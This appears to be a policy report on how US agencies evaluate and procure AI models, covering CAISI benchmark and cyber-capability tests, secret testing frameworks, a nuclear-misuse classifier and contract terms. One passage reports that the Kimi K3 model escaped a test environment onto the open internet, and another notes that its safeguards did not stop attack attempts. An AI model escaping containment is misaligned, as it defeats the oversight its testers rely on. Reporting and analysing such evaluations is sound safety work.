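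By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The centre's public list of its work at NIST includes reports on only a handful. The public therefore knows roughly how many evaluations are unreported, but not which models they covered or whether any went badly.

### Checking a developer's scores

One published evaluation shows how useful an outside test can be. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from a Chinese company. The model is open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights and anyone can run it, so CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission. CAISI ran the model on rented or government computers, using the settings DeepSeek recommends.

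DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five fields. It chose them before seeing any results, and two included tasks the public could not see. The results on five of the nine show where the disagreement came from.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
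|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (partly private set) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's model nearly kept up on the two best-known public tests but fell well behind on the other three, which DeepSeek's report did not feature. CAISI also reran GPQA-Diamond and reproduced the score DeepSeek had claimed. Like Milgrom's salesman, DeepSeek had published true figures that made its product look better than the full set would have. An agency could not have discovered this by checking each published figure.

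CAISI gave each model a single score using a method borrowed from school examinations. It treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumed that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

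That calculation assumes that a model has one general ability, which is doubtful when leading models' abilities are so uneven. DeepSeek's model tied with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini on hacking but beat it by seven points on one of the mathematics tests. A buyer with a particular job in mind should look for the benchmark closest to that job and ignore the total.

Readers also have some reason to treat CAISI's findings with care, because its mission, as the Department of Commerce describes it, includes representing American interests abroad and helping to secure US dominance of international AI standards. A centre with that mission might welcome a finding that a Chinese model lags. Choosing the benchmarks in advance guards well against such bias, but outsiders can't rerun PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private.

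### A hacking score and a claim file

CAISI's agreements with developers concern national security, chiefly the risk that a model will help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. A joint test with AISI, the British institute, shows what cyber testing involves. In July 2026 the two centres examined Kimi K3, another open-weight Chinese model, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

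In one exercise, called "The Last Ones", models had to break into an imitation corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. In the other exercise, models had to write code that exploits 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

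The two centres acknowledge that the imitation network has no defenders and that models are not penalised for setting off alarms. There were also few attempts, and one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even so, the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks is useful to anyone who defends a network.

A test for dangerous abilities is much less useful to a benefits agency choosing a tool to summarise claim files. A model's ability to break into a network doesn't show whether it will leave a diagnosis on page 40 out of a summary. The centres also tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. The agency will buy a version with safeguards on, inside an integrator's system, and needs to know whether that system refuses legitimate medical questions. Evaluating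 products for federal purchasing requires different tests, and CAISI has a separate arrangement to help GSA with these evaluations.

Such tests may not even reveal every danger in their own field. According to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna (Khanna (2026)), Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and onto the open internet in August while an outside researcher was testing it. The joint assessment had measured how well the model attacked a network when told to, which is separate from how it behaves when nobody has asked it to attack anything. That unprompted behaviour is probably more important to an agency that plans to give a model access to its computers.

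### The order of 2 June

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), changed how the government tests American models. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

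The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". These selected organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, would get the model early to strengthen their defences. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. The final version expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval.

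Developers and researchers will see the government's assessments only "as appropriate", and the order is unclear about who decides what is appropriate. Its next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. That phrase could refer only to the decision that a model is covered, but Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, read it as including the decision to share results. On Budd's reading, a developer could hand over its model for a month and never learn the results.

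About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, in which the instruction reflected growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

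Budd wrote to Cairncross and another White House official at the end of June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He accepted the security case for the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where it could. He argued that published findings help American companies and researchers improve their own tests, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had warned businesses away from unsafe products.

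### Did the centre stop publishing?

CAISI continued to publish after June, so news reports in the autumn that it had stopped publishing its research were overstated. NIST's list shows that it released assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing. In December it was seeking comments on a draft about measuring how much AI improves people's performance.

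The public does not get full reports on the American models that federal agencies mostly buy, and largely did not get them before June either. When the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, it published joint pre-release testing with its British counterpart, but its more recent reports mention American models mainly as a comparison for Chinese ones. The June instruction therefore took away less than the headlines suggested, though it also removed the prospect of better reporting.

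The administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish, as appropriate, tests of whether Chinese models censor their answers or repeat the Communist Party's positions. CAISI included such scores when it evaluated an earlier Kimi model in November 2025. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that they had disappeared from recent reports. Security concerns do not easily explain the omission, because a censorship score would not help a hacker. It would give some help to an agency deciding whether its staff may use a Chinese model.

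### Secret questions and secret rules

An official told the press that the White House had completed the voluntary framework by the August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The White House then showed the text only to invited companies, on 4 August. The order did not require publication, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and the White House declined to comment on the plan to withhold the text.

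Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed at the meetings. The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. It does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities or national security risks that would bring a model within its scope. During the review period, the government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from several offices would take part in each review.

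The storage rules address a reasonable fear among developers. The Congressional Research Service warns that holding sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Leaving out open models is harder to defend on security grounds. A developer can withdraw or repair a closed model if it finds a serious problem, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so an early warning is more useful for an open model. The government may have judged that the best open models were too far behind to matter yet, or it may not have wanted to discourage American companies from releasing them.

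Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the White House was protecting national security, avoiding outside comment or acting for some other reason. Smaller developers also have a commercial complaint. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

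The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. Some weeks later, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents anyway, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

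The test questions need to stay secret because developers could otherwise train for them, and because a detailed account of a successful attack would help others repeat it. Neither reason applies to the rules, so the government could publish the conditions for taking part, the kinds of risk it tests for and the names of the developers that signed up. It might have to keep the exact threshold classified if publishing it would reveal which abilities worry the government most.

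Without a list of participants, an agency can't tell which developers stayed away, which is the same problem readers of METR's risk report have. The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary scheme may leave other gaps, because the criteria might be too narrow or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concentrates on the NSA, which helps to set the standard and then judges which models meet it. If the NSA makes a technical mistake, no outsider can catch it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models instead. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation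 also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

This modest change would keep the classified parts classified, but it would add time to a review of at most 30 days. The research centres would be well placed to correct an error in the NSA's method, but they depend on the Pentagon for much of their work, so they would be less able to resist it if it had fallen out with a developer.

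### Closer to the White House

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months, and the director of NIST has been filling in since. By October the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

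That month the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that, because of coordination problems with Commerce, the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

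In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had asked officials at the US centre for AI safety to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its sources were two anonymous former officials. Critics told the AP they feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Supporters thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs the money because its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

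The White House has a fair point about coordination. Five or six agencies now help test models, and a developer would rather give its model to the government once than several times. The centre was never as independent as a court, because the Commerce Secretary answers to the president. But being part of NIST gave the people who measure a model some separation from the people who have to defend a policy towards its maker. An informal reporting line reduces that separation, and because nobody has published its terms, an agency reading a favourable report can't tell who had a chance to change it.

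The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, criticises the order's choice of leading agencies. It argues that the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to direct the government's whole response to AI risks. It also argues that staff cuts have deprived the government of decades of cybersecurity experience.

### Britain publishes and the EU can insist

AISI also works inside a government department and depends on developers' consent, but it tells the public more. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports its results for a named American model. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step test. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

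Because AISI published those figures, anyone can compare them with the later results for Kimi K3, which averaged 17. If the two tests set similar limits, a model that anyone can download matched Opus 4.6, a leading American model from February, within about five months. The figures do not explain how to carry out any of the 32 steps, which is good evidence that a centre can report on dangerous abilities without adding much to the danger. AISI publishes similar comparisons for open-weight models.

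AISI cannot insist on access, however, and had no legal remedy when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

The EU's AI Act empowers the European Union's AI Office to demand information from any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU. If the information is insufficient, or if the Office suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through an API or by other technical means, including to source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after most of the duties on developers of new models.

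| | United States (Order 14409) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary framework | Voluntary arrangements; open models need no permission | Legal power |
| Models covered | Closed models above a classified cyber threshold | Those that AISI chooses and can obtain | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| Who hears the results | Officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The developer and often the public | The European Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
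| Penalty for refusing | None in the order | None | Fine |

The European power lets officials investigate whether a company complies with the law, but it does not guarantee them a month with every new model before release. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have helped in a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. And a legal order can more easily get evaluators access to a model than willing help from the engineers who know its weak points.

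### After a quarrel

Anthropic's cooperation with the government on voluntary testing survived the worst of their dispute. The Decoder still counted the company among CAISI's partners in May, after the bans of February and March, and Anthropic staff attended the White House meeting on the framework in August.

It did not look very voluntary by then. In June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Forlini says effectively took both models off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before it could offer them again. According to Just Security, an online law journal, Commerce has often used this kind of order for chip shipments to China, but never so broadly. The order apparently barred foreign nationals anywhere from using the models. On its face, that would have included AISI's evaluators, unless Commerce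 gave them a licence.

OpenAI and Google both let the government see new models before releasing them in July. Both already had agreements with CAISI and may have been glad to do so. They had also just seen a competitor temporarily lose its two best products, which would make a company hesitate to refuse even a voluntary request. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the treatment of Anthropic affects companies' willingness to comply.

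The same leverage could make developers less candid. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which imposes export controls, and the department says the centre's mission includes working with the bureau that runs them. A developer that shows CAISI an alarming result can't be sure that the result won't contribute to a decision to ban the model. It might still hand over the model but volunteer less about where to look for problems, and evaluators with 30 days would find that hard to detect.

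Access could also end without public notice, because a developer frustrated with the administration could stop submitting models, or the administration could stop inviting a developer it disliked. Under a framework with no public list of participants, the benefits agency would keep buying the developer's models without knowing that the government no longer tested them.

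## Can agencies and developers test a system together where it will be used?

To find out whether a tool can summarise its claim files, the benefits agency has to run the tool on those files with its own caseworkers. Even a full report from a government testing centre would not show this. The agency would learn more by testing with the developer, who knows how the model tends to fail, perhaps by skipping footnotes or confusing two patients with the same surname. The agency can add its knowledge of which mistakes hurt claimants, and both sides would see the results.

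### From choosing tasks to deciding

| Step | What the agency brings | What the developer brings | Where secrecy can break the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the tasks | The commonest claims and those where a mistake does most harm | Kinds of input that have caused trouble elsewhere | The agency can't describe a classified task; the developer can't reveal another customer's failures |
| Build the test set | Real files and correct answers | Variations that might expose a known weakness | Medical privacy, classification |
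| Set the pass mark | The cost of each kind of mistake | A realistic error rate | Rarely |
| Run the test | The integrator's complete system and ordinary caseworkers | The exact version it will deliver | The developer guards the weights; the agency may bar engineers without clearances |
| Study the failures | The files that went wrong | Likely causes and possible fixes | The developer can't read the files, or won't explain its training methods |
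| Decide | The decision and the reasons for it | Advice on uses to avoid | Some reasons may be classified |

Secrecy does the most damage when the two sides study the failures. Suppose the tool leaves out a diagnosis in 12 of 1,000 files. If engineers could read those files and the passages the integrator's software sent to the model, they might find that the diagnosis never reached the model in nine cases and that the model overlooked it in three. The integrator would then have nine failures to fix and the developer three. If the agency could share only the total, each company could reasonably suspect that the other was responsible.

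Showing the developer those files conflicts with OMB's advice to test on data the vendor can't access. The agency can do both if it keeps the files hidden until the test is over, then shows the developer the failures and uses new files to check the fix.

### A nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, and Anthropic found a way to work together even though neither could show the other its best evidence. They wanted a classifier that could detect when someone might be using Claude to help develop a nuclear weapon. NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

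NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and tested it on invented prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

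In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were dangerous, which would leave roughly 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. Even with no false alarms on 80 prompts, the true false alarm rate could be nearly 4%. At that rate, false alarms could outnumber correct detections, as they could with OpenAI's classifiers at the Pentagon.

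When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers. This is better evidence than the results on invented prompts, because the testers did not know the classifier was running.

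Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier work grew out of a partnership on using Claude safely in top secret environments. President Trump's ban on Anthropic's products damaged that relationship. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, NNSA told its teams in early March 2026 to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether these orders covered the classifier.

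### Tests without the developer in the room

The Pentagon has given Anthropic a much smaller role in its tests. The Pentagon and its cloud providers try each new Claude model on simulations of real tasks, check its security, and compare its answers with model baselines. The district court found that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this evaluation. The company only responds to feedback and requests.

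This makes it hard for Anthropic to influence the result and lets the Pentagon keep the prompts as secret as it wants. But the testers may not know which weaknesses to look for. Before each test, Anthropic could give them a list of what Amodei called its models' "edge cases, and failure modes" without seeing any of the prompts, and the Pentagon would be free to ignore it.

Civilian agencies can try models on USAi, a platform run by GSA. According to GSA, federal staff can use it for free to compare AI systems on tasks such as summarising documents and writing code before their agency buys one. Dashboards show agencies how much their staff use the tools.

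In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with CAISI to improve the testing. GSA expects CAISI to provide tools and methods, help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and support hands-on tests "within real federal workflows". GSA and CAISI also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that the two will create tools to measure performance after deployment.

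This could give the benefits agency some of the expertise it lacks. Its caseworkers could try three models on similar tasks, and CAISI's specialists could help determine whether the differences were meaningful. But neither announcement includes a role for developers in the tests or a commitment to tell them what went wrong. The choice of models also depends on politics. Less than three weeks before the agreement, GSA suspended every Anthropic model on USAi.

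An agency that wants to design its own test can start from NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's goals. The agency would still need people with time to use the method.

### A neutral host for data and models

If a developer and an agency won't show each other their material, a third party can hold material from both. NIST launched a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. As NIST (2026) describes it, a data provider submits a private dataset and a task, a model provider submits a model, and NIST runs the model on the data. The data provider learns how leading models do on its task, and the model provider learns how its model compares with others. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect the dataset and the model as controlled unclassified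 information, a category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

AITE began with three tests and one open-source model, which NIST calls "Example Model 1". NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the tests, and its *AITE Test Results* gives the first scores. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

| What the model has to do | Trials | Score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from an image whether a tiny electronic device contains one quantum dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
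| Judge from an image whether somebody has correctly identified the variants in a stretch of human DNA | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.56 (0.55–0.57) |
| Decide from three video frames whether a public safety emergency is happening | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.07 (0.03–0.10) |

On the DNA test, the model did worse than flipping a coin, which would have an average error rate of 0.5. A laboratory could learn this without releasing its images. The emergency test depends on knowing how much each type of error matters, because its score weights missed emergencies and false alarms differently. A fire service and a shopping centre might want different weights, and could then prefer different models.

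NIST posts the results of every system submitted to AITE and names the organisation that submitted it. This improves on METR's risk report, because a company could withdraw from that report without the public knowing. But a developer that expects a bad score can still choose not to submit its system to AITE.

The programme is a limited form of shared testing. A developer that can't see the withheld data will struggle to find out why its model failed. The tests leave out the integrator's software and the caseworkers. NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, and even the programme's long-term plans don't include classified data.

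DualChem, a benchmark published in October 2026, combines government and private expertise differently. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, made it under a research agreement with CAISI. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Government specialists then helped set the scope and question categories. Chemistry experts wrote 600 questions about laboratory work that could serve legitimate research or a harmful purpose, and Scale keeps the questions private.

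*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50% and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and 48% with a model's help. The models often recognised that a question might have a harmful use but answered most of those questions anyway. An agency relying on a model card that reported only how well a model recognises dangerous requests would not learn how often the model answers them.

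Like CAISI's other national security tests, DualChem is little help in choosing a tool for claim files. It also took a long time to produce. Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025, 20 months before they had a benchmark to publish.

### Does the Pentagon have the people and the time?

The armed forces have long tested equipment where they will use it. In operational testing, ordinary troops try a new system under realistic conditions. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

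The office mainly oversees tests that the armed services carry out on major weapons and other large programmes. The cuts therefore leave fewer outsiders to notice when a service has made a test too easy, but they don't prove that the people testing Claude were short-handed. The Pentagon had also left most of its Responsible AI posts unfilled.

The deadlines are also tight. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, which introduced the "any lawful use" rule, calls for the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The Pentagon has a good reason to hurry, since a long approval process would leave staff using models worse than an opponent's.

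Thirty days is enough to repeat an existing test. Three people can mark 1,000 summaries in seven working days if each summary takes ten minutes. If a shared test finds a serious fault, thirty days is probably too short, because someone has to study the failures, and a fault in Claude itself means waiting for a replacement model. Testing new uses takes longer still, because the testers need to write new tasks and find troops to try them.

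The Pentagon could gain time by starting its tests before a model's public release, when CAISI already tests some models. It could also meet the deadline for low-risk office work and delay the model's use in weapons planning. With its present staff and timetable, the Pentagon can probably check whether a new model is worse than the old one at familiar tasks, but it will have trouble investigating unfamiliar tasks.

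### Starting with 100 patients

Another way to save time is staged release, in which people start using a system before testing is complete, but only in a few cases and under close supervision. The developer and the agency loosen the supervision as evidence builds up.

Utah is using joint testing for AI that prescribes medicine. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

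Suppose the AI makes a certain mistake with one patient in 100, and a physician who looks at the case always notices. The mistake has a 63% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients, when the physician can stop it before it affects anyone. The chance that it appears among the first 500 is over 99%, but by then someone may already have used the wrong cream. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500.

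An earlier Utah pilot illustrates how sampling can be slow to catch rarer mistakes. Since January 2026, software from Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10%. If one renewal in 1,000 is wrong, the sample will include a wrong one about once in every 10,000 renewals. By then, about ten patients will have received a wrong renewal.

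Utah is the regulator in both pilots and buys nothing; the company's customers are patients. In the Doctronic agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cites its power to grant "limited regulatory mitigation", meaning temporary relief from some rules. An agency buying a system could set similar stages for itself, and would have an advantage over Utah because it would hold the records of what happened next.

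The benefits agency might have caseworkers read the whole file for the first 100 claims before they look at the summary. For the next 400, they could decide from the summary, while a colleague checks it against the file within a week. After that, the agency could check a small sample of claims each week, with extra ones from unusual kinds of file. It could report every omission to the developer and the integrator, with names removed. The agency would need to restart the stages when either company made a major change.

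Staged release works best when mistakes show up quickly and the agency can undo them. A missing diagnosis may meet both conditions if the claimant can appeal. A mistaken missile strike meets neither, so the early stages for a targeting system would have to be exercises, or real cases in which the system's advice has no effect.

### When everybody wants a pass

A joint test can produce a misleading result even if no one lies, because people who spend months on it usually want it to succeed. The developer wants the sale, the officials may have an adoption target, and the engineers on both sides have become colleagues.

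Suppose the benefits agency will accept a tool that omits a diagnosis in at most 1% of files, and it tests the tool on 200 files. A tool that actually omits a diagnosis in 2% of files has a 24% chance of passing by luck. If it doesn't pass, the two teams adjust a setting and try again with another 200 files. Even if the adjustments do nothing, the tool has a 66% chance of passing at least once in four attempts, and the teams will probably believe they fixed it.

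GSA's announcement of its agreement with CAISI has some of this bias towards a pass, since the stated goal is to help agencies "adopt AI faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". Staff judged by that goal have little to gain from finding a tool unsuitable. Scale's incentives are more mixed. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cares about. A company hoping for that work needs to please officials, but finding problems can also help it sell more tests.

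In Utah, the office that negotiated the agreement with Doctronic also runs the programme under which the pilot operates. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the parties signed it. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot already included many "substantive adjustments and guardrails", and said the department looked forward to involving the board more.

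The evidence so far favours the state. According to Hooper Lundy, comparisons with supervising clinicians' decisions indicate that reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". That is reassuring about mistakes a clinician would spot when reviewing a renewal, but it is weaker evidence about a patient whose diabetes slowly gets worse because nobody examined them. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, acknowledges that the pilot can look like a modest step but calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook". The board might have raised such doubts before the pilot began, when changing the plan would have been easier.

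Keeping the developer out of testing, as the Pentagon does, removes only one of the parties that want the system to pass. Pentagon officials who have promised a new model within 30 days also want it to pass. Excluding the developer also means losing its help in finding faults, and that loss outweighs the benefit of removing one interested party.

The two sides would do better to choose the tasks and study the failures together, but leave the marking and the decision to other people. The benefits agency and the developer could write down the pass mark and the maximum number of attempts before the first run, and record every attempt. Caseworkers from another office could mark the hidden files without knowing which tool had produced each summary. The head of the appeals office could make the final decision, since that office's staff would have to deal with the claimants if the tool went wrong.

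## What can a contract secure when neither side can check?

The benefits agency could write its pass mark and its limit on attempts into its contract with the developer. If the developer broke the contract, the agency could demand a remedy, but only if it discovered the breach.

Whether a penalty deters a breach of contract depends on its size and the chance of discovery. Suppose a vendor can save $500,000 by skipping a test it has promised to run, and the contract sets a $2 million penalty for skipping it. If buyers discover one skipped test in ten, the expected penalty is $200,000, so the vendor gains by breaking its promise. It stops gaining once the chance of discovery reaches 25%. The buyer could instead raise the penalty above $5 million, but careful vendors might then refuse to sign, and even a penalty that large wouldn't deter a breach that nobody can discover.

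| Promise | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|
| Vendor: 30 days to test a new model before it replaces the old one | The agency either has access or doesn't |
| Vendor: the tool leaves out a diagnosis in at most 1% of files | The agency's marking of a random sample |
| Vendor: prompt notice of incidents and harmful changes | The agency's own retest, or news from somebody else |
| Vendor: no training on the agency's data | The developer's training records |
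| Vendor: deletion of the agency's data at the end | A search of the vendor's computers and backups |
| Agency: no forbidden uses | The agency's prompts and records |

An agency can use its own staff to enforce the promises about access and accuracy. It would have to inspect the vendor's internal operations to enforce the ban on training or the duty to delete, and the vendor would have to inspect the agency's to enforce a limit on use.

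### Required and merely encouraged

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), OMB memorandum M-25-22, sets the basic rules for federal AI contracts. It covers purchases that agencies have advertised since the end of September 2025, and older contracts when agencies renew them. It does not apply to national security systems, intelligence agencies or common commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors.

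Contracts must let the agency regularly monitor the system's performance and risks, for instance every three or six months. Vendors must provide "the access and time necessary" for an independent evaluation. The contract must describe the vendor's own testing, and it must not stop officials from sharing the results within the government. These terms help an agency detect breaches of other terms.

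Agencies have more choice about what happens when the model changes. Vought encourages them to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies "should consider" asking for notice before a vendor adds AI features. An agency could therefore follow the memorandum and still have no right to the earlier version if an update made its tool worse.

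### GSA's clause, from March to October

GSA has gone further in the clause it wrote for its own contracts. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and made contractors responsible for their AI suppliers. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company selling a document tool to Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that a large developer complied with the whole clause, although its only agreement with that developer was standard click-through terms.

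The milder June draft gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix a violation before GSA could end a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring. GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will reports that it remains in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. GSA planned to add the clause to its main long-term supply contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

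The final clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had argued for this over the summer, writing, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The change exempts companies that cannot see or affect the government's use. But a developer that gives its model to a cloud company and never handles the agency's data may owe the agency nothing under the clause, even though it knows the most about how the model has changed.

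Several of the contractor's duties require only "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts". The agency will know whether it received access to a new model, but it may struggle to show that the contractor could have provided it. Vague wording can hurt contractors too. The government may assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factors it chooses. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who doesn't know what that phrase means and fears that officials could use it to reject a vendor whose content they dislike. A contractor accused of breaking such a term would have trouble proving that it had complied.

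### When the model changes

The most useful new terms concern model replacement. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that before retiring or replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the successor alongside it. The overlap is at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The government may also run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, with the integrator's prompts and document sources in place.

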